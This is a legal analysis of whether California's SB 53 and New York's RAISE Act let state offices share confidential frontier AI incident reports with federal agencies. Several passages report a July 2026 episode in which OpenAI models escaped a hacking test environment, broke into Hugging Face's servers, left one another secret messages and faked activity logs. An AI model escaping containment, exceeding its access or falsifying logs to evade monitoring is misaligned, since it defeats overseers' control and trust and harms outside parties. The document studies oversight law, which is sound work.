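# Can California and New York pass confidential frontier AI incident reports to federal agencies?

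## What the states receive and why a federal agency might need it

California and New York require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents confidentially to a state office. Those offices may pass the reports to a federal agency, such as the FBI or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), because each state's statute contains a sharing clause, which lets the office send reports to other parts of government. It is harder to determine how far each clause reaches, whether a report stays confidential after the state shares it, and how an official should send one when the state has no agreement with the federal government.

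### The two statutes

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener shaped SB 53 around the recommendations in its final report of June 2025. The legislative staff analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) calls the new bill's approach "very light-touch" because developers must disclose how they manage risk, but the state sets no standard for how well they do it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the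 first frontier AI safety law in the country.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers file incident reports with the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, through a portal hosted by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC).

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original text with wording close to California's and put a new office inside the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator, in charge of the scheme. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the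 office will have no reports to share until then.

Both legislatures defined the covered companies in the same way. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. It is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The developer is "large" if the group it belongs to had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

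Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. Only SB 53's heavier duties are limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes the whole law that way. New York's act has two limits of its own. It covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research.

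Besides incident reports, large frontier developers must send each state office a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California also receives covered employee reports, which come from protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The sharing clauses treat these documents differently, so an official has to know which kind they are handling.

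### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), four kinds of event are reportable. In plain words:

1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
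4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The January 2026 print of the bill that amended the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, in the same words. An event that qualifies in one state will therefore qualify in the other if the model has some connection to New York.

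Two of the four kinds of incident are defined in terms of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which matters if the incident involves a model that a federal agency was using.

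The reporting threshold is high. The first and third kinds of incident require that someone has already been hurt or killed. The second, on its natural reading, requires harm on the scale of the definition. Only the fourth can occur without injury or destruction. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and no one was physically harmed, neither state's law would require the developer to report the theft. According to the committee analysis of SB 53, legislators responded to opposition in part by narrowing some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm."

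California's reporting threshold has already had one public test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, when the models broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

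KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a popular but overly broad explanation of that result, attributing it partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the fact that the models were being tested does not settle the matter. Mission Local also reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer's monitoring. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because the fourth kind also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this episode showed one.

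For now, the state offices will hold few reports and perhaps none. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official figures should come in the anonymized annual report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor starting on 1 January 2027, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's equivalent requirement begins a year later.

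The volume of reports could rise quickly. After the July hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations came out on 18 November, and a few days later Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The definitions above may therefore be out of date after December 2026.

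### When a report arrives, and when it may not

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. In New York, it will have 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A New York developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off that determination. From 2027, the New York office could receive a report of the same event about 12 days before Cal OES does. The gap may close, since Newsom's expert panel recommended cutting California's deadline to 48 hours, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

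Both statutes set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns of a critical safety incident likely to kill or seriously injure someone imminently must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Neither statute requires that authority to be the state office, so a developer that calls the FBI on the first day has met the duty. In the most urgent cases, a federal agency may therefore know of the incident well before the state does, which makes it much less important whether the state may share its report.

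The statutes do not make clear whether the developer must then also report to the state office. In both, the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the 24-hour paragraph. Wiley reads New York's version as adding a duty, so a developer that has gone to law enforcement must still report to the office within 72 hours. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 treats California's version as an exception. The developer has 15 days to report "unless" the threat is imminent, in which case it reports to law enforcement instead. Wiley's reading is the better one for both states. A developer can easily comply with both paragraphs, and each state office's duty to review incident reports would make little sense if it never received the most serious ones. Still, a developer's lawyer could argue the other side, so an official at Cal OES should not assume that nothing has happened because a company has not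 reported.

The 24-hour duty also applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. A theft of model weights that has hurt no one does not qualify as the first kind of incident, even if the thief plainly intends to use them, so the theft alone does not trigger the duty. Developers may still alert authorities voluntarily. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face hack, even though Cal OES regarded the hack as not covered by the law.

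### What a report contains

Both states require an incident report to contain the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Suppose OpenAI had filed a report about the July hack. The date would be 9 to 13 July 2026, and the reasons would be a sentence or two of legal argument. The statement might be that several models left their test environment during an internal security test and entered another company's servers. The answer to the fourth item would be yes. The report would be accurate and satisfy the statute, but an investigator could do almost nothing with it. The useful facts are in the Assembly's background paper and the accounts it draws on. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that linked their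 test environment to the internet. They had obtained credentials, taken over outside computing resources and reached accounts on several other online services, and Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions. A responder would want to know which flaw, credentials and services were involved, and whether anyone still had access. The four items don't require any of that, or even the name of the model, the name of the victim or a telephone number.

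A developer must report the four items and may add more. It may also amend its report when it learns more, though neither statute requires it to. New York's office will be able to make rules requiring additional information after an incident. Every large frontier developer must also give that office three named contacts, whose job includes answering inquiries from the office and "other governmental entities", so a federal agent with only a New York report would know whom to call. SB 53 does not require developers to file a list of contacts. In either state, the report alone is closer to a tip than to a full record of the incident, and its main value to a federal agency is in prompting it to ask the developer for the rest.

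### What a federal agency could do with it

Federal agencies have powers that a state emergency office or a financial regulator lacks. The FBI can investigate a crime across state lines, obtain federal search warrants and work with police forces abroad. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. He said it would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and predicted an indictment or sanctions. Cal OES cannot indict anyone or impose sanctions. CISA can warn operators of vulnerable software and infrastructure nationwide and help them close the flaw. A federal sector regulator, which supervises one industry such as banking or energy, can question the firms it oversees and order them to act. California's reports go to Cal-CSIC, which already exchanges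 threat intelligence with federal partners.

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to send a critical safety incident report to a federal agency. Mission Local observed in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, described the federal government as still grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses, and the following week Newsom spoke of California as filling a vacuum. A more general federal law, such as one on cyber incidents, may require a developer to notify an agency, depending on the facts of the case and the developer's line of business. Otherwise, a federal agency will learn of an incident only if someone chooses to report it. That could be the developer, the victim or an employee, since SB 53 protects covered employees who report certain dangers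 or violations to a federal authority. If none of them does, the agency would have to hear of it from the state office.

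## What California law lets Cal OES send

Section 22757.13(e)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, allows the Attorney General or Cal OES to transmit reports of critical safety incidents and covered employee reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies", according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The clause's only other sentence lists risks that the sender must weigh, so officials have to settle most practical questions from the clause's wording and the provisions around it.

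### The wording of the clause

Either the Attorney General or Cal OES can send a report without the other's consent. Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, while voters elect the Attorney General separately. If a governor at odds with the federal government told Cal OES to withhold a report, the Attorney General could still send it, provided his office had a copy. The clause covers only reports, so it does not authorize him to share what he obtains by subpoena in a lawsuit against a developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced such a suit against OpenAI in November 2026, and it cites the Hugging Face hack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*.

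The clause uses "may", which Section 19 of the same code defines as permissive, so Cal OES can send every report it gets or none. The clause sets no deadline, requires no agreement with the federal side and gives the developer no right to notice before or after a report is sent. Cal OES could adopt any of these as its own practice. It could also send a redacted copy or an extract, since the power to transmit a report surely includes the power to transmit part of it.

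The Legislature limited state recipients to "appropriate" agencies but did not limit federal recipients this way. Cal OES may therefore send reports to the FBI, CISA, a sector regulator or a committee of Congress. Lawmakers do not seem to have had one agency in mind, since the same section lets Cal OES accept compliance with any federal body's comparable reporting rule in place of state reporting.

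Cities, counties, other states, foreign governments and private companies are not on the list of recipients. Under this clause, Cal OES could not forward a report to the New York office, the San Francisco police or the company whose servers a model had broken into. It could send the report to the FBI or CISA and ask them to warn that company, which is a reason to involve a federal agency early.

The phrase "reports of critical safety incidents" covers more than developers' mandatory filings. Members of the public can use the same Cal OES mechanism, and the clause does not distinguish their reports from a company's. Hugging Face, for example, could have filed one about the July hack. SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold, and Cal OES could send those reports too.

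The clause is less clear about events that turn out not to be critical safety incidents, but the better reading covers any event that the developer reported as one. Cal OES decided that the July hack fell below the threshold. If OpenAI had first reported it as a precaution, a strict reader could argue that the filing was never a report of a critical safety incident and that the clause did not apply. But the statute requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, so a filing must count as a report before Cal OES has assessed the event. Developers also have a reason to prefer this reading. The public-records exemption uses almost the same words, so a filing that fell outside the sharing clause would probably lose its protection from public requests as well.

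### What Cal OES must weigh before sending

When it transmits a report, Cal OES "shall strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, a frontier developer's cybersecurity or national security. Cal OES must consider these risks, but SB 53 does not dictate the outcome. In its annual report to the Legislature, by contrast, Cal OES "shall not include" information that would compromise the same four interests. Lawmakers could have repeated those words here if they had wanted a trade secret to block a transfer to the FBI. SB 53 does not define "strongly", and the word seems to add little in law beyond a warning that Cal OES must give the risks more than token consideration.

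Trade secrets are usually the easiest of the four. A report with only the required items is unlikely to contain any, but a fuller voluntary account might describe how a company trains or monitors its models. Cybersecurity is harder, because a report that identified a flaw like the one in OpenAI's proxy before anyone had fixed it would be as useful to an attacker who got into CISA's email as to CISA. Cal OES could reduce that risk by using a secure channel, or by sending the technical details only to the team that handles software flaws.

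Public safety and national security can be reasons to send a report or to withhold it. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, sending a detailed report exposes more people to dangerous knowledge, but withholding it may leave the people who could prevent an attack uninformed. The duty applies "when transmitting reports", so on its face it requires Cal OES to weigh only the dangers of sending. A careful official would also record the dangers of not sending, because they are usually the reason for the transfer.

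A court could review a decision to send a report, although the developer would rarely learn of the decision in time to seek review. The usual route in California would be a petition for a writ of mandate under section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to order an agency to perform a legal duty or correct an abuse of discretion. The judge would consider whether the agency followed the procedure the statute requires and whether its decision was arbitrary or had no evidence behind it, not whether the transfer was wise. Cal OES could lose if its official skipped the mandatory step of considering the developer's cybersecurity, but it would very probably win if the official wrote a paragraph on each risk before sending the report. A court would be even less likely to overturn a decision not to send, since SB 53 imposes no duty to send anything.

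California courts allow people to sue before a document leaves an agency. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), an appeals court held that a teacher could sue to stop his school district from releasing records about him under the public-records law, although he lost on the merits. A developer could similarly sue to block a transfer, but it would have to show that the transfer was unlawful, and the sharing clause expressly permits transfers of incident reports. Once the FBI has a copy, a state court has little power to get it back. If the developer sued for damages, the state could invoke its immunity for discretionary decisions by public employees. Courts reserve that immunity for officials who actually weighed the options, which is another reason for Cal OES to record its reasoning.

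### Internal-use summaries

The web page for Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* has a single portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, two kinds of documents with different sharing rules.

| Document | In the sharing clause? | Public-records exemption? | Further limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report from a developer | Yes | Yes | Possibly the need-to-know rule, if the incident involved internal use |
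| Incident report from a member of the public | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes | Possibly the same |
| Covered employee report | Yes | Yes | Confidentiality during the first review, if the employee called the Attorney General's hotline |
| Internal-use summary | No | Yes | Need-to-know rule |

The internal-use summary is the difficult document, and it may well be the most common, because developers file it on a regular schedule, while an incident report requires a rare event. The summaries may also cover models the company has not released. A federal agency concerned with national security would probably find them more interesting than most incident reports.

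The argument that Cal OES may not send internal-use summaries starts with their omission from subdivision (e), which lists only incident reports and covered employee reports. Subdivision (f), the public-records exemption immediately below it, lists all three. Courts often treat such an omission as deliberate. Subdivision (b)(2) also supports the argument, because it requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports related to internal use to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". California agencies also have only the powers that the constitution or a statute gives them, expressly or by implication, so the lack of a prohibition does not by itself allow Cal OES to send the summaries.

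The bill's history also supports this side. The version of 8 July 2025 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their own websites, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's first analysis. By September, the bill required them only to send Cal OES a confidential summary, and the committee's second analysis lists that change among those made to address opponents' concerns. A developer could fairly argue that confidentiality was part of the compromise.

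A public-records exemption only lets an agency refuse requests from the public and does not stop it from sharing records with another agency. This is a weak argument for sharing, though, because incident reports have the same exemption, and the Legislature still gave Cal OES an express power to send them.

They can also rely on the word "personnel", though a law that requires an office to limit access to personnel would more ordinarily mean the people who work for that office. The statute does not specify "personnel of the office", and "need to know" comes from the handling of classified information, where it can cover people in several agencies. A CISA analyst working on a flaw in a developer's internal systems might well have a specific need to know what the summary contains. But even if "personnel" includes that analyst, subdivision (b)(2) only limits who may see a summary and gives Cal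 OES no power to send it to them.

Their best argument is that another law may authorize the transfer. SB 53 does not make subdivision (e) the only way a document can leave Cal OES. The office has general emergency powers, and Cal-CSIC has its own authority to share information about cyber threats. If either authority clearly covered a particular summary, it would still apply even though the sharing clause omits that summary. The need-to-know rule would then apply to the transfer, so Cal OES would have to choose specific recipients and be able to explain why each needed the document.

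SB 53 is better read as barring Cal OES from sending these summaries to federal agencies in ordinary cases. It gives Cal OES no power to send them, and a general emergency power is a weak basis for bypassing a confidentiality rule that the Legislature wrote specifically for these summaries. But nothing in SB 53 requires an absolute ban, which would stop Cal OES from passing on a summary that revealed an imminent attack even where another statute plainly authorized the warning.

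An official can often avoid the dispute because the developer wrote the summary and is generally free to give it to a federal agency. Cal OES can ask the developer to do so, or the federal agency can ask the developer directly. SB 53 publicly requires large developers to file these summaries, so a request need not reveal anything that Cal OES learned from one. If the developer refuses, the official needs a specific power under another law and should get legal advice before relying on it.

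The need-to-know rule may also apply to some incident reports. It covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which could include a report on an internal test like the one behind the July hack. The phrase most likely refers only to the summaries, because it comes right after the paragraph that sets up the channel for submitting them, and subdivision (f) also calls them reports. Still, Cal OES would lose little by sending the incident report under the sharing clause and addressing it to named people who need it, instead of to a general mailbox.

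### Covered employee reports

The clause also covers reports that employees make under the Labor Code chapter beginning with section 1107. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. Neither ground requires that anyone has been hurt. An employee could therefore report a dangerous theft of model weights that the developer had no duty to report, so an employee's report may be more useful to the FBI than anything the company files.

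Sending a report to a federal agency can also expose the person who made it. A company may have only a few people doing the relevant work on a given model, so removing the person's name may not hide their identity. If a federal agent calls the company and mentions something that came up in a meeting of six people, the company can narrow the source to those six. SB 53 prohibits retaliation, but a legal claim would not restore the person's anonymity.

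The whistleblower provisions offer employees little protection when the state forwards a report. According to the committee's summary, a large developer must run an internal process that employees can use anonymously, and the Attorney General must anonymize and aggregate the information about employee reports that goes to the Legislature and Governor each year. The summary lists no rule about revealing an employee's identity when forwarding a report. The sharing clause requires the sender to strongly consider a developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity, but it does not mention the employee.

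An older law, section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, gives some protection to people who call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General must refer their calls to the appropriate government authority. During the initial review, the Attorney General or the agency handling the call must keep the information confidential, including the identities of the caller and the employer. Employees who report by another route cannot count on this duty. Even for hotline calls, it covers only the initial review, and a federal agency might not consider itself bound by a California statute.

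The Attorney General, rather than Cal OES, will usually have to decide whether to send an employee's report. SB 53 protects covered employees' disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list Cal OES. An employee who uses the Cal OES portal as a member of the public may therefore fall outside SB 53's protection, although California's general whistleblower law may still apply. Cal OES should warn employees about this on the portal.

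Whichever office holds the report should ask the employee before passing it on. A willing employee can go directly to a federal authority, with SB 53's protection, and control what that authority learns. If the employee objects and the danger is too serious to ignore, the office can send the facts in its own words. This is safer than blacking out the name on the original, because the wording and choice of details can also identify the employee.

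### Why the clause leaves Cal OES a choice

Lawmakers probably added the clause between 8 July and 5 September 2025, the same period in which they moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to Cal OES. The committee's description of the reporting scheme in the 8 July version does not mention a power to pass reports on, and neither does its overview of the amendments it proposed that month. Its analysis of the 5 September version lists the power to transmit. The bill analyses do not give a reason for adding the clause.

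The sharing clause does not look like a concession to industry, because it is not on the September analysis's long list of changes that answered opponents' objections. It may have been added for administrative reasons. After the move, an emergency office held the incident reports while the Attorney General enforced the law, and each might need to send documents to the other or to outside agencies. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI systems after their release. That purpose fits a broad power to share, but it does not prove that lawmakers had the FBI in mind.

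Cal OES has much less freedom when someone reports a chemical spill. Under section 8589.7 of the Government Code, it "shall immediately inform" particular agencies of a hazardous release, depending on the type of spill. It does not weigh trade secrets or national security first. For a reportable oil spill, Cal OES must inform the state's administrator for oil spill response, the State Lands Commission, the California Coastal Commission and the regional water board. For a ruptured pipeline, it must inform the State Fire Marshal.

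California's lawmakers wrote the spill law to require Cal OES to pass reports on, which confirms that "may" in SB 53 allows sharing but does not require it. The spill law is less useful as a model for federal sharing because every agency on its list is state or local. For many spills, federal law separately requires the person in charge of the facility or vessel to call the National Response Center, a federal reporting line. No equivalent federal duty covers AI incidents as such.

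There are good reasons not to copy the spill law outright. A water board needs to know where the oil is, and telling it rarely makes the spill worse. An AI incident report could contain enough detail to help someone repeat the incident, and which federal agency should receive it depends much more on the facts. Cal OES could still use its existing discretion to decide that it will send any report of a continuing intrusion to a federal agency on the day it arrives, unless a senior official records a reason to wait. That would preserve the weighing that SB 53 requires and make an urgent report less likely to sit unread over a weekend.

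### The September 2026 order and the November recommendations

California may soon change the law surrounding the clause. Newsom's September order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites "inaction by Congress" and revelations about AI agents trying to defeat companies' security protocols. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order directs the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES, convene national experts and recommend changes to state law. The instructions the article lists, including one to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, concern what companies must do and report, and none deals with sharing reports with federal agencies.

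The agency responded with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists "expand safety incident reporting" among the report's proposals, and the *Los Angeles Times* explains that the expansion would cover loss-of-control incidents. CalMatters describes a proposal to expand the reporting of AI safety incidents "to government agencies", which could include federal agencies, though the article does not say so. Neither the proposals listed in the governor's release nor the *Los Angeles Times* article mentions a change to federal sharing. These are short accounts of a long document, so the omission is only weak evidence that the report leaves the subject out.

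Cal OES may send reports of critical safety incidents, so widening the definition of that term would let it send more kinds of reports, even if legislators left the sharing clause unchanged. The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill in 2025. The sharing clause will cover reports from both groups if legislators add them to the definition of a covered employee, but it may not if legislators write a separate set of protections.

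The recommendations would also produce documents that the current clause does not cover, because they are neither incident reports nor covered employee reports. Licensed auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings, and Cal OES would investigate after every emergency shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

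The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Members can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The bill should either add the new documents to the sharing clause or state that Cal OES may not send them. Otherwise, the argument over internal-use summaries will recur over an auditor's findings or a shutdown investigation, perhaps when the FBI needs the documents urgently.

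## What New York law will let its office send

From 1 January 2027, section 1422(5) of the General Business Law will let the New York office send incident reports to "other governmental entities". The clause also expressly covers internal-use summaries, which cause most of the difficulty in California. It does not name the federal government, so before sending a report to the FBI or CISA, an official must decide whether federal agencies count as governmental entities, which they very probably do.

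### Who may send, and which documents

The text that the New York State Senate printed in January 2026 gives only "the office" the power to send reports. The office answers to the superintendent of financial services, a governor's appointee who runs DFS. Unlike California's Attorney General, New York's cannot send reports under the clause, but is the only recipient it names. The office "shall consider" sending the Attorney General incident reports and summaries "as appropriate", but may decide not to. The act does not limit what the Attorney General may do with a copy, so a governor who wanted to keep a report from federal agencies would have to stop it before the Attorney General received it.

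The Attorney General also enforces the act, which gives developers a reason to keep their incident reports short. A large developer that fails to report an incident, or to follow its own published safety framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A candid report could be evidence that the developer broke its framework. Because the office must consider handing the report to the Attorney General, many developers' lawyers will advise a short one, which will also leave any federal agency that receives it with less information.

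The office "may" transmit, so it has no duty to send anything. The clause adds "at their discretion". Because "their" is plural and the office is singular, the phrase read literally gives the discretion to the receiving agencies. The drafters almost certainly meant the office, since an agency cannot exercise discretion over a report it doesn't know exists, and the factors listed next are ones a sender would weigh.

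As in California, the office could forward reports from the public as well as from developers. An engineer at a developer should be careful about filing one, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions and the engineer would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. The clause does not require the office to consider whether a forwarded report would identify its author, but the office should ask the author before forwarding it.

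For internal-use summaries, the office must also follow section 1422(2)(b), which requires "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to personnel "authorized to know the information". This wording is easier to reconcile with sharing than California's need-to-know rule, because once the office decides to send a summary to a particular CISA team, it can authorize the team's members to know its contents. The office should still address the summary to them by name.

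The clause does not mention the disclosure statement that every large developer must file, which lists its owners and three contacts. The office can probably still give an FBI agent a contact's name and telephone number. The act bars the office only from publishing the contact details, and a contact's duty to answer other governmental entities would achieve little if the office could not tell those entities whom to call. The act offers less support for an implied power to share the list of owners.

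It is also unclear whether the office can share a developer's answers to follow-up questions. Suppose an official calls the developer and learns which software flaw the model used. A note of the call is not clearly a report of a critical safety incident, although it may be the most useful document in the file. The official can avoid the problem by asking the developer to file the answer as an amended report, which the act allows and the sharing clause covers.

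### What the office is to consider

The clause directs the office to make its decision "considering for example and without limitation" five factors:

- the severity of the incident
- potential ongoing risks
- legal or regulatory obligations
- the need to coordinate with other governmental agencies or other entities
- the availability of information

Severity and ongoing risk are simple enough to apply to an incident report. A summary may not describe an incident, so the office would have to consider how severe the assessed risk is. The clause does not specify whose legal obligations count. They could be the office's own, the developer's duty to notify a federal regulator, or a federal agency's duty to act on what it learns.

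"Availability of information" could refer to whether the recipient can get the facts elsewhere, or to whether the office knows enough to send anything useful. After the July hack, for example, a state report might have added little because OpenAI was already in touch with law enforcement. The list is open-ended, so the office can consider both points and others, such as how well the recipient keeps secrets.

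Most of these factors are reasons to send a report. The reasons to withhold one are in a separate paragraph, under which the office "may consider, at its discretion" the same four risks that Cal OES must strongly consider. The New York office could ignore those risks, and a developer could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the office had done so.

A developer could still challenge a transfer under Article 78 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules, the usual way to contest an agency's decision. The judge would ask whether the office followed lawful procedure, made an error of law or acted arbitrarily. If the office emailed a full description of an unrepaired flaw to a dozen agencies without considering who might intercept it, a court could call that arbitrary even though the act doesn't require the office to weigh such risks. As in California, the office would defeat most challenges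 with a short written record of the factors and risks it considered.

### Whether "governmental entities" includes federal agencies

The act defines sixteen terms but not "governmental entity," so a court would start with the ordinary meaning, which includes the FBI. The definition of "person" supports this reading because it covers companies, associations and any other "nongovernmental" organization. The act therefore distinguishes public bodies from private ones without separating state bodies from federal ones.

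The same phrase appears in the provision on developers' contacts. If it excluded federal agencies, a developer's contact would be responsible for an inquiry from a town fire department but not for one from the FBI. The legislature probably didn't want that in an act about biological weapons and cyberattacks, where federal agencies have much of the expertise. According to its findings, incident reporting is meant to keep "public authorities" promptly informed of risks to public safety, and the findings don't limit those authorities to New York's. One of the five factors is the need to coordinate with other agencies, which are also not limited to state ones.

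A developer trying to block a transfer would probably start with the clause's protection for shared documents. The clause exempts reports that the office sends to another governmental entity from disclosure under article six of the Public Officers Law, New York's Freedom of Information Law. That law does not apply to federal agencies, so the exemption would not protect a report held by the FBI. The developer could argue that lawmakers who expected federal agencies to receive reports would have included a protection that applied to those agencies.

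The developer could add that the state records law uses similar words when it defines an agency to include any "other governmental entity" that performs a function for the state or its municipalities. Perhaps the drafters of the RAISE Act had that definition in mind when they referred to the records law in the same paragraph. But the definition limits "governmental entity" to bodies that serve the state or its municipalities because the term would otherwise cover more, and the RAISE Act has no such limit. The exemption also still has a purpose if federal agencies can receive reports, because it protects the copies that go to the Attorney General and other state bodies. New York's legislature could not have exempted a document from the federal records law in any case.

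If the office accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's, another provision of the act requires developers to send the office copies of their reports when they send them to "federal authorities". This wording gives developers only a weak argument that the sharing clause would have named federal agencies if the drafters had meant to include them. The substitution provision had to specify federal recipients because it concerns only reports that federal law requires. The sharing clause covers a wider group, so a general term is the natural choice. The substitution provision also shows that the legislature was comfortable with federal agencies holding these reports.

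The most serious objection rests on a comparison with California's law. New York's lawmakers took most of their text from SB 53, whose sharing clause lists the Legislature, the Governor, "the federal government" and state agencies, and they replaced that list with their own phrase. Courts sometimes treat such a change as deliberate. But the new phrase doesn't name the governor either, and nobody would argue that New York's office may not send him or her a report. The drafters were widening the clause in other ways, and they seem to have replaced the list with one broad term.

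The amendment's origins support that reading. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul thought the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the amendment addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's. Davis Polk, another law firm, likewise says her approval was conditional on amendments that would bring the act more in line with California's. If she and the legislature had wanted to depart from California by keeping reports from the federal government, they would probably have written that restriction into the act.

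A broad reading of "governmental entities" would also include the British government's AI Security Institute, and a judge might hesitate to let a state financial regulator send it confidential reports. The judge could exclude foreign governments without excluding federal agencies. Other American states are an easier case. On the legal site Lawfare, Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange the reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. If the office relied on the sharing clause to do that, "governmental entities" would have to include agencies outside New York, and it would then be hard to explain why the term excluded federal ones.

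Given these arguments, there is about a nine-in-ten chance that a New York court would allow a transfer to a federal agency. This estimate rests mainly on the statute's text. The sponsor's memorandum or the bill jacket (the file of letters and memoranda on a bill that reaches the governor) could change it, so DFS's lawyers should check both before the office sends its first report. A statement from DFS on who may receive a report would also help. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide that describes some of DFS's guidance to developers, mentions no guidance on that question.

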